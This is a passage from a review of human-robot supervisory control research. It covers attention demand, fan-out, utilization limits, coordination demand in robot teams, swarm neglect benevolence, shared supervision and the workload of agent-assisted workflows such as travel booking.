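These measures capture only time, which is one part of workload. Two minutes spent working out why most of a group of robots has stopped count the same as two minutes spent sending them to their next targets, although the first task is probably much harder. Time is often enough to show that a supervisor can't handle another robot, but it can't show how the supervisor will feel at the end of a shift.

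### The case for time

If people can solve only one complex problem at a time, as Cummings and Mitchell assume, then they can't spend the same minute on a robot and another task. They should therefore do more of a secondary task when the robot takes less of their time. Crandall's drivers, for example, attempted more arithmetic problems when the robot shared the steering.

Time measures workload better in some jobs than in others. In *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, Lee, Kolling and Lewis call it a natural measure for jobs made up of many brief tasks in sequence. Air traffic control is the usual example, because the job gets harder mainly as more aircraft arrive.

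### The case against

Mental workload has several rival meanings. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) lists, among others, the demands of the task, the effort a person makes to meet them, and the person's performance. Attention demand measures the task's demands, and two people can make very different efforts to meet the same demands.

Time is an incomplete measure even of demands. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 proposal by Hendy and colleagues to describe workload by both intensity and duration. Suppose two robots each need 2 minutes of attention after every 10 minutes alone. One needs the supervisor to approve a routine delivery. The other is searching a flooded building, and the supervisor has to remember which doors are jammed and decide which rooms to give up on. Both have an attention demand of 17% and a fan-out of 6, but few people could run six of the search robots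 for long. Interaction time also leaves out the effort of keeping those doors in mind while working with other robots.

Researchers also disagree about how to count watching:

- In the 2005 studies by Crandall and colleagues, watching a robot before clicking "Done" counted as interaction.
- In Crandall and Cummings (2007), *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, the software inferred interaction from mouse activity, so silent watching afterwards counted as neglect.
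- Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, count it as part of switching time, together with the time spent choosing the next vehicle. To separate the two, they would have to know what the supervisor was intending to do.

Counting 5 minutes of watching in each 10-minute run as attention cuts the example robot's fan-out from 6 to 1.7, as in the earlier trust figures.

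### A robot with and without a planner

*Plan or not* (2014) describes attention demand as a common indicator of mental workload, and reports an experiment in which participants also answered questions about their workload. Nineteen students each worked with a simulated humanoid robot in an office building after a disaster. They had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible, and also had to solve three-dimensional puzzles. Some doors were blocked, and a minute into the session the students, but not the robot, learned which ones might be.

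One group had a robot with a planner, which highlighted its next planned action. After every action, both kinds of robot beeped and gave the student 10 seconds to choose another. If the student did nothing, the planning robot carried on with its plan, while the other robot waited.

Fan-out was 2.30 with the planner and 1.66 without it, implying attention demands of about 43% and 60%. The groups differed significantly in attention demand, in how long they spent on the puzzles and in how accurately they solved them. Teams with the planner did better at reporting rooms. A student and a robot without the planner did no better than the planning robot alone.

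The planner saved time, but the two groups rated their mental workload almost identically (p = 0.98). The questions covered how easy the robot was to work with and how much work it took to interact with it.

The paper's explanation is that people did not trust the planner at first and preferred to make their own choices. They let more of its actions go ahead as the session went on, but stepped in more often again near the end. Over a longer job, the planner might have made the work feel easier.

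Other explanations are possible. The planning robot still beeped after each action, so people had to decide just as often whether to step in, even if each decision took less time. They could also spend any time they saved on the puzzles, so both groups may have been busy throughout. With only 19 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

The study also doesn't establish how the planner affected situation awareness. The paper reports no significant difference, with F(1,17) = 3.50 and p = 0.67. But that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.08, so the evidence that awareness was unaffected is weaker than the reported p-value implies.

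### Utilization and the 70% limit

Utilization is the share of time the supervisor is busy with any work, not just with one robot. If every robot gets help on time, utilization equals the sum of the robots' attention demands plus the share of time spent on other work. The fan-out equation gives the team size at which utilization reaches 100%, which leaves no time for rest or surprises.

People seem to struggle well before that point. Lee and colleagues cite three studies:

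- Schmidt (1978) simulated air traffic control and found that the average delay rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%.
- Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that performance fell significantly above 70% when people redirected cruise missiles in flight. The participants were 42 US Navy personnel, who supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. With 16, their situation awareness also suffered.
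- A 2010 study by Cummings and colleagues found a similar effect at 70% when people worked with planning software to control several drones.

For the robot with a fan-out of 6, a 70% limit gives 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the supervisor should run four. Four robots take 67% of the supervisor's time, and a fifth would raise this to 83%. If the supervisor also spends 10% of the time writing reports, only three robots fit within the limit.

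Some of the delay at high utilization would happen even if the supervisor never got tired or confused. Suppose requests arrive at random from many machines, and the time each one takes also varies at random. By standard queueing theory, the average wait equals the average interaction time at 50% utilization, and rises to 2.3 times that at 70%, 4 times at 80% and 9 times at 90%. So a steep rise in delays is not, by itself, evidence of mental overload.

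People may also direct their attention less efficiently when they are busier. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) used utilization, or busy time, as a stand-in for workload from moment to moment. In their experiment with 74 people, higher utilization went with longer waits caused by inefficient attention. Including this relationship made their simulation more accurate, both for the teams they had observed and for other team structures.

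An average over a whole session can hide short periods of overload. As Lee and colleagues point out, 70% utilization over 20 minutes could mean 14 minutes of work and a 6-minute break, or two rounds, each with 7 minutes of work and a 3-minute break. Designers of software that takes over some of the work before a person is overloaded would need to know whether the timing of work and breaks makes a difference.

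In one experiment, 28 students set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions. They had breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds, each followed by 75 to 240 seconds of continuous work. Overall utilization was always 90%, but utilization measured from the start of the latest break rose from a low of about 33% to 90%.

The chance of an error rose linearly with this running figure, from about 28% at the lowest utilization to 36% at the highest, with no sudden change at 70%. Errors did not build up from one stretch of work to the next, and the length of the breaks made no significant difference.

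Because the running utilization figure rose during each stretch of work, the study can't separate the effect of being busy from the effect of time since the last break. The students also filled in the NASA-TLX after each sequence, but Lee and colleagues analysed only the errors, so we don't know whether the students felt their workload rise with utilization.

The 70% limit is therefore best treated as a safety margin. It is a sensible starting point for planning, but there is no good reason to think that supervisors become overloaded as soon as they exceed it.

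### Too little to do

Low utilization can be a problem too. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Christin Hart (2010) had 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets with the help of an automatic planner, and the supervisor approved attacks on hostile targets. People worked three to a room and had snacks, magazines, phones and internet access.

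The software prompted operators to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Not counting time spent watching, the mission required only 1.87% of their time on average, but they were busy for 11.4% of it because they created extra searches and asked for new plans. Utilization was about the same in all three groups.

This extra activity makes attention demand hard to interpret. Measuring it from what people did would give a figure six times as high as the vehicles needed. But the 1.87% they needed is no better as a guide to team size, because it implies that one person could run 53 such teams, which assumes that a bored supervisor notices every request.

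Hart's team also coded video of the participants. On average, people gave the screen their full attention 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time, and gave it no attention 44% of the time. Full attention declined over the four hours.

Distracted operators sometimes performed well. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) report that the second-best performer scored only 1% below the best despite being distracted for almost a third of the time. He switched back to the task often enough to help the automation when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session. For these top performers, the timing of their attention probably mattered more than its duration.

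In Hart's analysis, people who were busier, as measured by utilization, found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. The planner did most of the tracking, and people's extra commands interrupted it. These are correlations, so keener participants may have been both busier and better at finding targets.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a disagreement about why attention lapses during long periods of watching. Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and notes that real workplaces may be different. Warm and colleagues argue that lapses come with automation however good the display is, because automation turns controllers into watchers. If Warm and colleagues are right, a longer neglect time could make lapses more likely even as it lowers attention demand.

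In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), people did two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts helped people who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could stay focused.

### Three classes of measure

Attention demand doesn't show whether a supervisor attends to the right machine at the right time. To cover this, Crandall and Cummings sort measures into three classes:

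- Interaction efficiency is how well interactions work. It includes interaction time, the robot's average performance during an interaction, and the supervisor's awareness of that robot's situation.
- Neglect efficiency is how well a robot works while the supervisor is elsewhere. It includes neglect time and average performance during neglect.
- Attention allocation efficiency is how well the supervisor divides time among the robots. It includes the time spent choosing a robot, the quality of those choices, and waits caused by unnoticed problems.

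Some measures belong to more than one class. The time a robot spends queueing, for example, depends on all three.

They tried these measures in the experiment described earlier, in which 12 people did best with four to six robots. The conference paper gives average times for each team size. The last two columns here follow from those times, assuming that each robot repeats a cycle of interaction, neglect and waiting.

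| Robots | Interaction time (seconds) | Neglect time (seconds) | Wait time (seconds) | Supervisor busy | Fan-out with wait time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 74% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 84% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 90% | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 93% | 1.6 |

The fan-out formula with wait times gave nearly the same answer for every team size, because neglect time and wait time rose together, but that answer was much too low. Crandall and Cummings took the consistency as a sign that predictions need measures from all three classes.

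People also did best when they were busy for 84% to 90% of the time, well above the 70% limit. Applying that limit strictly would have left them with one robot. However, the sessions lasted only eight minutes, and people might not have done as well if they had been that busy for a whole afternoon. People with few robots also made extra work for themselves by adjusting routes.

Crandall and Cummings then built a simulation with measures from all three classes. It used the full range of their observations of how robots behaved with and without attention, how long people took to choose a robot, and which one they chose, rather than averages. They ran it 10,000 times for each prediction.

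Measurements from one team size gave reasonable predictions for others, including the general trends in objects collected and robots lost. The predictions were slightly pessimistic and got worse as the difference in team size grew. Predictions based on two-robot teams were the least reliable for larger teams. One likely reason is that, as the team grew, people used the robots differently and chose the right one less often.

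A later report, *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), describes a second experiment, with 64 people. A model built from one version of the system made reasonably good predictions about versions with a different interface or more capable robots. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme write that interaction time and neglect time alone are "not rich enough" for such predictions.

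Poor allocation of attention can also make a large robot team do worse than a small one. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, found that people with eight robots could have matched their results with six by leaving two unused, but only three of 16 did so. Having the computer dictate which robot to help next was not enough to solve the problem. They concluded that the computer's predictions should guide supervisors but leave room for their judgement.

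None of these models measures effort directly. They can predict how many objects a team will collect without showing whether the supervisor finds the work exhausting.

### Which measures to combine

The right combination depends on the decision:

| Decision | Measures to combine | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two designs is better? | Attention demand, the machine's average performance, and workload ratings such as the NASA-TLX | A design can save time without making the work feel easier |
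| How many machines should one person run? | Measures from all three classes, taken with teams close to the planned size, and utilization | People behave differently with larger teams |
| Can someone do this for a whole shift? | Utilization over short periods, plus ratings or physiological measures over a full shift | Short sessions miss fatigue, and averages hide busy periods |
| Is a quiet monitoring job safe? | Required and actual utilization, where people are looking, and how quickly they respond to rare events | Low utilization can hide both boredom and the strain of watching |

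Whatever the decision, researchers should record watching separately from both interaction and neglect where they can. Others can then recalculate attention demand either way.

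## How do the demands change with the kind of robot team?

The fan-out equation assumes that every extra robot adds the same amount of work, which is true of only one kind of team. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, distinguish three classes by how the supervisor's effort grows with the number of robots, n:

- Constant, written O(1): the supervisor draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves. The command takes as long for 5 robots as for 500.
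- Proportional, written O(n): each robot works independently and needs its own instructions, such as a list of waypoints.
- Faster than proportional, written O(>n): the supervisor has to make the robots' actions fit together, for example by timing several aircraft to attack at the same moment.

The notation comes from computer science, where it describes how much longer a program takes as its input grows. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, give a formula that covers all three classes, where N is the number of machines the supervisor interacts with:

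Team interaction time = f(N) × interaction time for one machine

The function f stays constant for the first class, equals N for the second, and grows faster than N for the third.

The earlier robot needs 2 minutes of attention in every 12. Suppose a swarm of these robots needs one 2-minute command in total, independent robots need 2 minutes each, and coordinated robots need 2 minutes each plus 30 seconds for every pair, because each robot has to coordinate with every other.

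| Robots | Swarm (minutes per round) | Independent robots | Coordinated robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 57 |

In a 12-minute round, the supervisor can run six independent robots but only four coordinated ones. Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes would raise these limits to 11 and six. Making each robot more capable therefore raises the limit less for a coordinated team, unless the robots also take over some of the coordination.

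Sycara and Lewis present these growth rates as a hypothesis. They also show that the class depends on the command as well as the machine, because the same drones can search an area, follow separate waypoints or attack together.

### Independent robots: whom to help first

With independent robots, the supervisor can deal with one at a time, so the order affects how long the robots wait. Suppose three robots have stopped and need 1, 2 and 6 minutes of help. If the supervisor works from the shortest job to the longest, the robots wait 0, 1 and 3 minutes, an average of 1.3 minutes. The reverse order raises the average to 4.7 minutes.

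Sycara and Lewis describe two experiments in simulated search and rescue, with robots that reported their own problems. In the first, supervisors did better when they could see the requests for help. But they did worse when shown only the oldest request than when shown the full list, even though every problem took equally long to fix and the order of fixing them should not have mattered.

The second experiment used four kinds of problem with different repair times. Showing supervisors the quickest repair first was as good as showing them the whole list at preventing false reports of victims, and both were better than showing the oldest request (p = 0.012). Supervisors also missed fewer victims when they saw the quickest repair first than when they saw the whole list (p = 0.003). The differences in how fast they marked victims and how many robots they rescued were less certain (p = 0.061 and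 0.057).

If the operator always helps the robot that is quickest to fix, a robot that needs a long repair may wait indefinitely while short repairs keep arriving. This rule also ignores how much useful work is lost while each robot waits. Sycara and Lewis contrast a robot that has rolled over, which achieves nothing until someone rights it, with one that can't get through a narrow gap but is still slightly useful because it keeps exploring an area the team has mostly covered.

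### Coordinated robots

Two robots pushing a box show why coordination takes so much attention. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the supervisor has to move the other robot to straighten it. The first robot then needs attention again, even if nothing has gone wrong with it, so its neglect time depends on what the other robot does.

Wang (2008), in *Human Control of Cooperating Robots*, extended the neglect model to cover this. While the supervisor is away from robot A, some of the time goes on controlling other robots so that they stay in step with A. Wang and Lewis call this occupied time (OT), and the rest is free time. The coordination demand (CD) of robot A is the share of its neglect time that is occupied:

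CD = OT / NT

It ranges from 0, when A needs no coordination, to 1, when the supervisor has no free time at all. A second measure, team attention demand (TAD), adds the time spent on A itself:

TAD = (IT + OT) / (IT + NT)

For example, if robot A needs 2 minutes of attention and can then run for 10, the supervisor might spend 4 of those 10 minutes coordinating robot B with A. Coordination demand is then 4/10, or 0.4. Team attention demand is 6/12, or 50%, because the supervisor is occupied for 6 of the 12 minutes.

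Coordination demand includes all the time spent on B, not just the extra time that working together requires. If B needed only 2 minutes, coordination demand would still be 0.2, but the pair would take 33% of the supervisor's time, the same as two independent robots. To find how much attention coordination adds, a researcher would have to compare team attention demand with the sum of the robots' separate attention demands.

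Wang tested the measure in a pilot and two experiments. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, by Wang, Lewis and Scerri, describes an early set-up in which three simulated robots looked for victims. The pilot compared robots that cooperated by themselves, robots that a person controlled individually, and mixed teams in which the robots cooperated but the person could step in. The mixed teams found more victims and searched a larger area than either of the others.

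The first test of coordination demand used the box. Fourteen people with no experience of controlling robots had eight minutes per session to push it down a simulated hallway with two robots. They also did a matching task whenever they could, which showed how much free time they had. Each person worked under three conditions:

- Two identical robots, which the person steered directly.
- Two identical robots, which the person could also send to waypoints.
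- The same waypoint control, but with one robot replaced by a less capable three-wheeled model.

Nobody did any of the matching task while steering the robots directly, so coordination demand was 1. With waypoints, people had some free time because both robots could move at once. Team attention demand was higher with two different robots than with two identical ones (p = 0.045), as expected, because uneven pushes turn the box more often.

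One person's coordination demand fell from 0.17 with identical robots to 0.11 with robots of different kinds, although the second job was harder. The person had switched to a strategy that was just good enough. A low coordination demand may therefore mean either that the robots work well together or that the supervisor has stopped trying to get them to work well together.

The second test in *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008) used a looser kind of cooperation. Nineteen people searched damaged buildings with three explorers, which could map but had no cameras, and three inspectors, which had cameras but could not map. To record a victim, an inspector had to see it in an area that an explorer had already mapped. Each session lasted 15 minutes.

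The explorers could map up to 20 metres away in one condition and 5 metres in another. In a third, the range was also 5 metres, but each explorer automatically followed an inspector.

Automatic following greatly reduced the inspectors' coordination demand (p < 0.001), and people found slightly more victims, though this difference was uncertain (p = 0.07). The longer range raised the explorers' coordination demand (p = 0.023), but people also found more victims (p = 0.004) and explored more of the building (p = 0.007). The extra coordination was useful because the larger map gave the inspectors more places to search, so people sent them out more often after each visit to an explorer (2.3 times on average, compared with 1.9).

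People visited the explorers more often when the range was short, but spent longer on each visit when it was long, probably because they were drawing longer routes. Which range seems to need more coordination therefore depends on whether a designer counts commands or times them.

Coordination demand did not predict how many victims a person found. People soon learned to control the two kinds of robot together but took longer to work out where to search, which the measure doesn't capture. The measure was more useful for finding problems, because unusual values pointed to sessions in which a robot had got stuck on a desk or the supervisor had forgotten about two of the robots.

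### Swarms that need time to settle

A swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by reacting to their neighbours. One command can direct all of them, but the supervisor has less control over individual robots. Sycara and Lewis add that designers fix most of a swarm's behaviour in advance, so it is hard to make the swarm do anything else.

An independent robot performs worse the longer its supervisor ignores it, but a swarm may perform better for a while, because its members need time to agree on what they are doing. A new command during that time can reduce its performance. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) call this neglect benevolence in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*.

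After a command to a swarm, the neglect curve may therefore start low, rise as the robots settle, and fall only later. Suppose a swarm starts at 30% of its capacity, climbs steadily to 60% after 2 minutes, and drops below 60% again after 9 minutes. With a threshold of 60%, the usual definition gives a neglect time of zero, because performance starts below the threshold. A supervisor who followed that definition would give another command immediately. If each command set the swarm back to 30%, a supervisor who gave one every minute would keep it from rising above 45%.

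The supervisor of this swarm needs to know how long to wait before giving a new command without doing harm, and how long the swarm can go before it needs one. Neglect time was meant to measure only the second.

Walker and colleagues tested this with 21 people, who each guided 40 simulated robots around a field to find 40 targets. People gave the swarm a direction, but each robot misjudged it slightly. Every two seconds, each robot adjusted its heading towards the average of its neighbours' headings, so the robots gradually came to move the same way. A new direction brought the errors back. People could also tell the robots to keep a certain distance from each other, which held the swarm together but interfered with the averaging if they gave this command too soon.

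Each person worked without delay, with a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per session | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked through neighbours they can sense. It mattered because a target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once. With a delay, people gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected, which Walker and colleagues take as evidence of neglect benevolence.

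This supports the idea that waiting helps a swarm settle, but it doesn't show that waiting improved the final result. People found fewer targets with the delay, and adding the prediction only let them find about as many as they did with no delay. The delay also made the swarm harder to steer, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of waiting from the harm of seeing everything late.

People also succeeded with different strategies. Some let the robots agree on a direction before spacing them out, while others spaced them out early and accepted less accurate headings. Both groups found about the same number of targets, so there may be no single best time to step in, even for one swarm.

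A mathematical proof provides stronger evidence that waiting can help. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined neglect benevolence, proved that it exists for a class of linear systems, and presented an algorithm for calculating the best time to give a command.

A single robot on a line shows how this is possible. Suppose its speed in metres per minute equals the number of metres left to its goal, so it slows down as it approaches. It has just set off for a point 10 metres away when the supervisor decides it should stop at 5 metres instead. If the supervisor sends the new command immediately, the robot slows down early and takes 3.9 minutes to get within 10 centimetres of the new goal. If the supervisor waits 42 seconds, the robot is already that close, and a command at that moment keeps it there. Waiting saves more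 than 3 minutes because the old command happens to move the robot quickly in the right direction.

Supervisors can't easily do this calculation in their heads, especially for a whole swarm. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could learn the timing by practice. The swarm was moving into one shape, and people had to decide when to redirect it to another. They learned to choose nearly the best time, and did better when the display made it easy to see how closely the robots agreed. This suggests that a supervisor can handle a rising neglect curve, given practice and a way to see whether the swarm has settled.

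### Displays and commands for large swarms

Even when the number of commands stays constant, adding robots can slow the work. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, online players used one shared command to push an object through a maze with between 1 and 500 robots. They finished fastest with about 130. The total force was the same for every swarm size, and the paper suggests that the best number may depend on the sizes of the robots, the object and the obstacles.

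Watching the swarm can also take more effort as it grows, unless the display summarises it. In another of the online games, players did best when they saw only the robots' average position and spread, and worse when they saw every robot. Early testers had found it overwhelming to track 100 robots. Players did worst with an outline around the whole swarm, because one robot stuck behind an obstacle stretched it out of shape.

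The demands also depend on the kind of command. The median time players took to build a small pyramid from blocks was four times as long when they could only push robots away as when they could attract them. In simulations, Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, similarly found that a person influenced a group more effectively through robots that the others followed than through "predators" that the others fled.

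A swarm sometimes does better with no supervisor. Sycara and Lewis report an experiment in which 32 people helped a swarm collect information that appeared at random places. An algorithm designed for the task beat the people in open spaces, but in cluttered environments, people who could select groups of robots and change their behaviour did better than the algorithm. So a swarm may need little attention in an open field but a lot in a building, even with the same number of robots.

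### More than one supervisor

If one person can run six independent robots, two people should be able to run 12. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo asked whether two supervisors would get twice as much done as one. They had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The rest had those six plus eight robots that cleared mines outside. A pair had the same robots as an individual, and its members could message each other.

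| Average after 20 minutes | One supervisor | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bombs found (bomb robots only) | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Bomb robots in use (bomb robots only) | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Mines cleared (both kinds of robot) | 28.0 | 30.5 |

A second person helped find some more bombs but hardly any more mines. Whetten and colleagues attribute the limited gain in bombs to task saturation, because there were only five buildings to search. They attribute the mine result to task diffusion, in which the work gets harder and less useful as it goes on. Most of the mines were near the entrances to buildings, where people could find them easily, and the rest were scattered over a wide area.

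Working in pairs did make the job easier. With both kinds of robot, people in pairs answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander, and they rated their mental activity 36% lower and the time pressure 27% lower. Whetten and colleagues conclude that the pairs had spare capacity that the task did not let them use.

In many pairs, one person took charge of the mines and the other handled the bombs. Pairs that divided the mine robots less evenly cleared more mines (a correlation of 0.89), but there were only eight pairs. The measure of specialization was the difference in how many mine robots each person ran, so a pair that ran more of these robots could have a larger difference and clear more mines, whether or not specializing helped.

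Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to test how spare capacity affects output. Each robot needed 10% of a supervisor's time, so the fan-out was 10. A supervisor with five robots could use some of the free time to visit them before they fell to the threshold. Total output was highest when half of the supervisor's capacity was spare, so five robots produced more than 10 did. Two supervisors with five robots each also produced more than one supervisor with 10, even after the simulation reduced the pair's output by 20% to account for communication.

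The size of this benefit depends on how much extra attention can improve a robot. In the simulation, a supervisor with 10 robots could raise each one to only 10% of its maximum performance before moving on, which left much room for improvement. Robots that already work near their best would gain much less. The general idea is still plausible, as Sycara and Lewis point out that supervisors can spend longer on a robot when they are less busy, and cite evidence that performance per robot falls gradually as teams grow rather than dropping suddenly at the fan-out limit.

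Two supervisors also have to decide whether to share the robots or split them. In theory, sharing is better because neither person sits idle while the other has a queue. If requests arrive at random and each supervisor is busy 80% of the time, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 4 times the interaction time with separate queues, but only 1.8 times with a shared one.

Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared the two arrangements with 24 pairs of people, most of them strangers. Each pair had 24 simulated robots, which explored on their own and sent back video. When people saw a victim in the video, they marked the location on a map. Half the pairs shared all 24 robots. In the other half, each person had 12 and could not see the partner's video.

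Sharing made no significant difference to how many victims people found or missed, or how many mistakes they made. But it did change the work:

| Average per 25-minute session | Shared | Split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time each person spent steering robots by hand (seconds) | 1,055 | 1,167 |
| Time each pair spent talking (seconds) | 178 | 53 |

People who shared robots reported lower workload on the NASA-TLX than people who split them, especially less effort and frustration. The busier member of a sharing pair had a lower workload than the busier member of a splitting pair, but the workloads of the less busy members did not differ significantly. Sharing pairs also had a larger gap between the two people's results. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the more skilled person was doing some of the other's work, which they call backup behaviour.

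Sharing pairs spent about 12% of a session talking, compared with 4% for the others. The extra talking may have been worthwhile, since sharing pairs that talked more made fewer errors. But this is only a correlation, and more careful pairs may just talk more.

Gao and colleagues also tested an alert that sounded when someone had spent 30 seconds on one robot. In pairs that split the robots between them, people without an alert took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim after it came into view. With an alert that only suggested moving on, they took 88 seconds. When the software forced them to switch robots five seconds after the alert, they took 129 seconds, perhaps because they had to work out what was happening with the next robot.

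### Ratios of people to machines in the field

The number of people per machine varies widely in practice. Goodrich and colleagues give figures from 2011 or earlier that range from three or more people for one Predator, a US military drone, to one person for 10 or 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Whetten and colleagues give a range from two or three people for one robot to one person for 16 robots.

Goodrich and colleagues report that the number of machines per person rises sharply when supervisors no longer have to approve each action and only step in to stop one. This is roughly the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A machine that acts unless vetoed can keep working while the supervisor is busy, instead of waiting for approval. But a Predator crew and a missile supervisor also do very different jobs, so the change in approval can't explain the whole difference in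 machines per person.

For fleets such as robotaxis and delivery drones, a ratio of vehicles to people means little unless it is clear which vehicles and people it counts. A hypothetical robotaxi company might own 1,000 cars, with 600 on the road, and employ 120 remote assistants, with 30 on duty. Each car on the road sends two help requests an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds.

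| What the figure counts | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Cars owned per assistant employed | 8.3 |
| Cars owned per assistant on duty | 33 |
| Cars on the road per assistant on duty | 20 |
| Requests for help per car per hour | 2 |
| Cars that would take all of one assistant's time (fan-out) | 60 |

All of these figures are correct, and the company could use any of them to describe how much human help its cars need. The assistants on duty are busy only a third of the time, but the company may still need them all, since several cars may need help at once and a car blocking a junction can't wait long. The ratio of 20 cars per assistant therefore reflects how long the company is willing to let cars wait as well as how capable the cars are.

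The number of requests is even less informative on its own. Two requests an hour could be two quick questions or two 10-minute rescues. None of these ratios includes the people who drive out to recover stranded cars, and that work may take far more time than remote help.

A regulator's limit on how many delivery drones one pilot may supervise is a legal maximum, and a company may run fewer on an ordinary day. To compare this limit with a fan-out, a researcher would also need to know how often the drones need help, how long the help takes, and what else the pilot has to do.

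## How do the demands differ between travel booking, hiring, medical treatment and other workflows?

People who use software to book a trip or arrange a meeting have to instruct it, answer its questions and correct its mistakes, much as a robot's supervisor does. In *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions*, Talamadupula, Srivastava and Kephart (2017) compared six jobs of this kind by rating each one high, medium or low on the robot measures of neglect tolerance, interaction time, attention demand and fan-out. The ratings are their judgement, not measurements of people at work.

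The aim was to help automated planners choose between plans that reach the same goal. These planners are programs that work out a series of actions, and researchers had mostly compared their plans by criteria such as cost, duration and robustness. Those criteria leave out the people who have to understand the plan and carry out parts of it.

The main example is a short trip from New York to Seattle, which needs a flight, a hotel and local transport. The flight determines the hotel dates, and the arrival time and hotel location determine the local transport. If the flight changes, the traveller may have to redo everything else, just as moving one robot in the box-pushing task made work for the other. A business trip also has to fit around meetings, and an international one may need travel documents.

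Suppose one plan for a trip takes 5 minutes of the traveller's attention, and another costs $40 less but takes 25 minutes because it uses three booking services. A planner that compares only prices will choose the second plan, even if the traveller would pay $40 to save 20 minutes.

### How the meanings changed

Talamadupula and colleagues adapted the four measures from *A Formal Framework for Studying Interaction in Human-Robot Societies* (Chakraborti, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2016), which proposed a way to study and evaluate interaction between people and robots that pursue goals. Chakraborti describes the idea behind this work in *Planning for Symbiotic Action* (2016): many household, hotel and security robots have their own tasks and share no goals with the people around them, so they are more like colleagues than teammates. He modelled their interactions with people at the level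 of resources, plans and goals, and argued that such settings need suitable measures of performance.

The original measures work poorly for robots that plan around people. In *Planning with Resource Conflicts in Human-Robot Cohabitation*, Chakraborti, Zhang and colleagues describe a rescue commander and a robot that share two medical kits. The robot predicts when the commander will need a kit and plans around that, even if its own plan gets worse. If all goes well, the two never interact, so interaction time is zero and the fan-out formula gives no upper limit on the number of robots one person can handle. Yet 20 such robots could easily get in the commander's way.

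By 2017, two of the four measures had clearly changed their meaning:

| Measure | Original meaning | Meaning in the 2017 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neglect tolerance | How long performance stays above a chosen threshold while the supervisor ignores the machine | How long the agent performs well without human intervention |
| Interaction time | How long the supervisor needs to bring the machine back to good performance, thinking included | Time spent communicating |
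| Attention demand | The share of the supervisor's time that one machine takes | The attention that the agent demands |
| Fan-out | The number of machines one person can run | The communication load on people, which grows with the number of agents |

The new definition of interaction time, which counts only time spent communicating, can leave out most of the work. If a traveller spends 5 minutes comparing flights and 10 seconds telling the agent which one to book, the interaction time is over 5 minutes under the original definition. Under the new one it could be just 10 seconds, depending on whether reading the agent's list counts as communicating.

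The meaning of fan-out changed even more, from the number of agents one person can run to the number a job involves. Suppose a separate agent handles each of the three bookings, and each needs 2 minutes of attention after every 3 minutes alone. Each agent takes 40% of the traveller's time, so the traveller can run 2.5 of them, which is fan-out in the original sense. But the trip involves three agents, which together need 120% of the traveller's time. Both numbers are useful because the traveller falls behind when the job involves more agents than one person can run, but this is hard to see when both are called fan-out.

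Not everyone adopted the new meanings. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review, still defines fan-out as the inverse of attention demand. But it lists several interpretations of neglect tolerance, including the time a machine operates without intervention, the time it takes to catch up, and the time it sits idle. A longer time is good in the first case and usually bad in the other two.

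### The ratings

This table orders the six settings by their ratio of interaction time to neglect tolerance, from highest to lowest, as far as the ratings show. The last column gives the difficulties that Talamadupula and colleagues describe.

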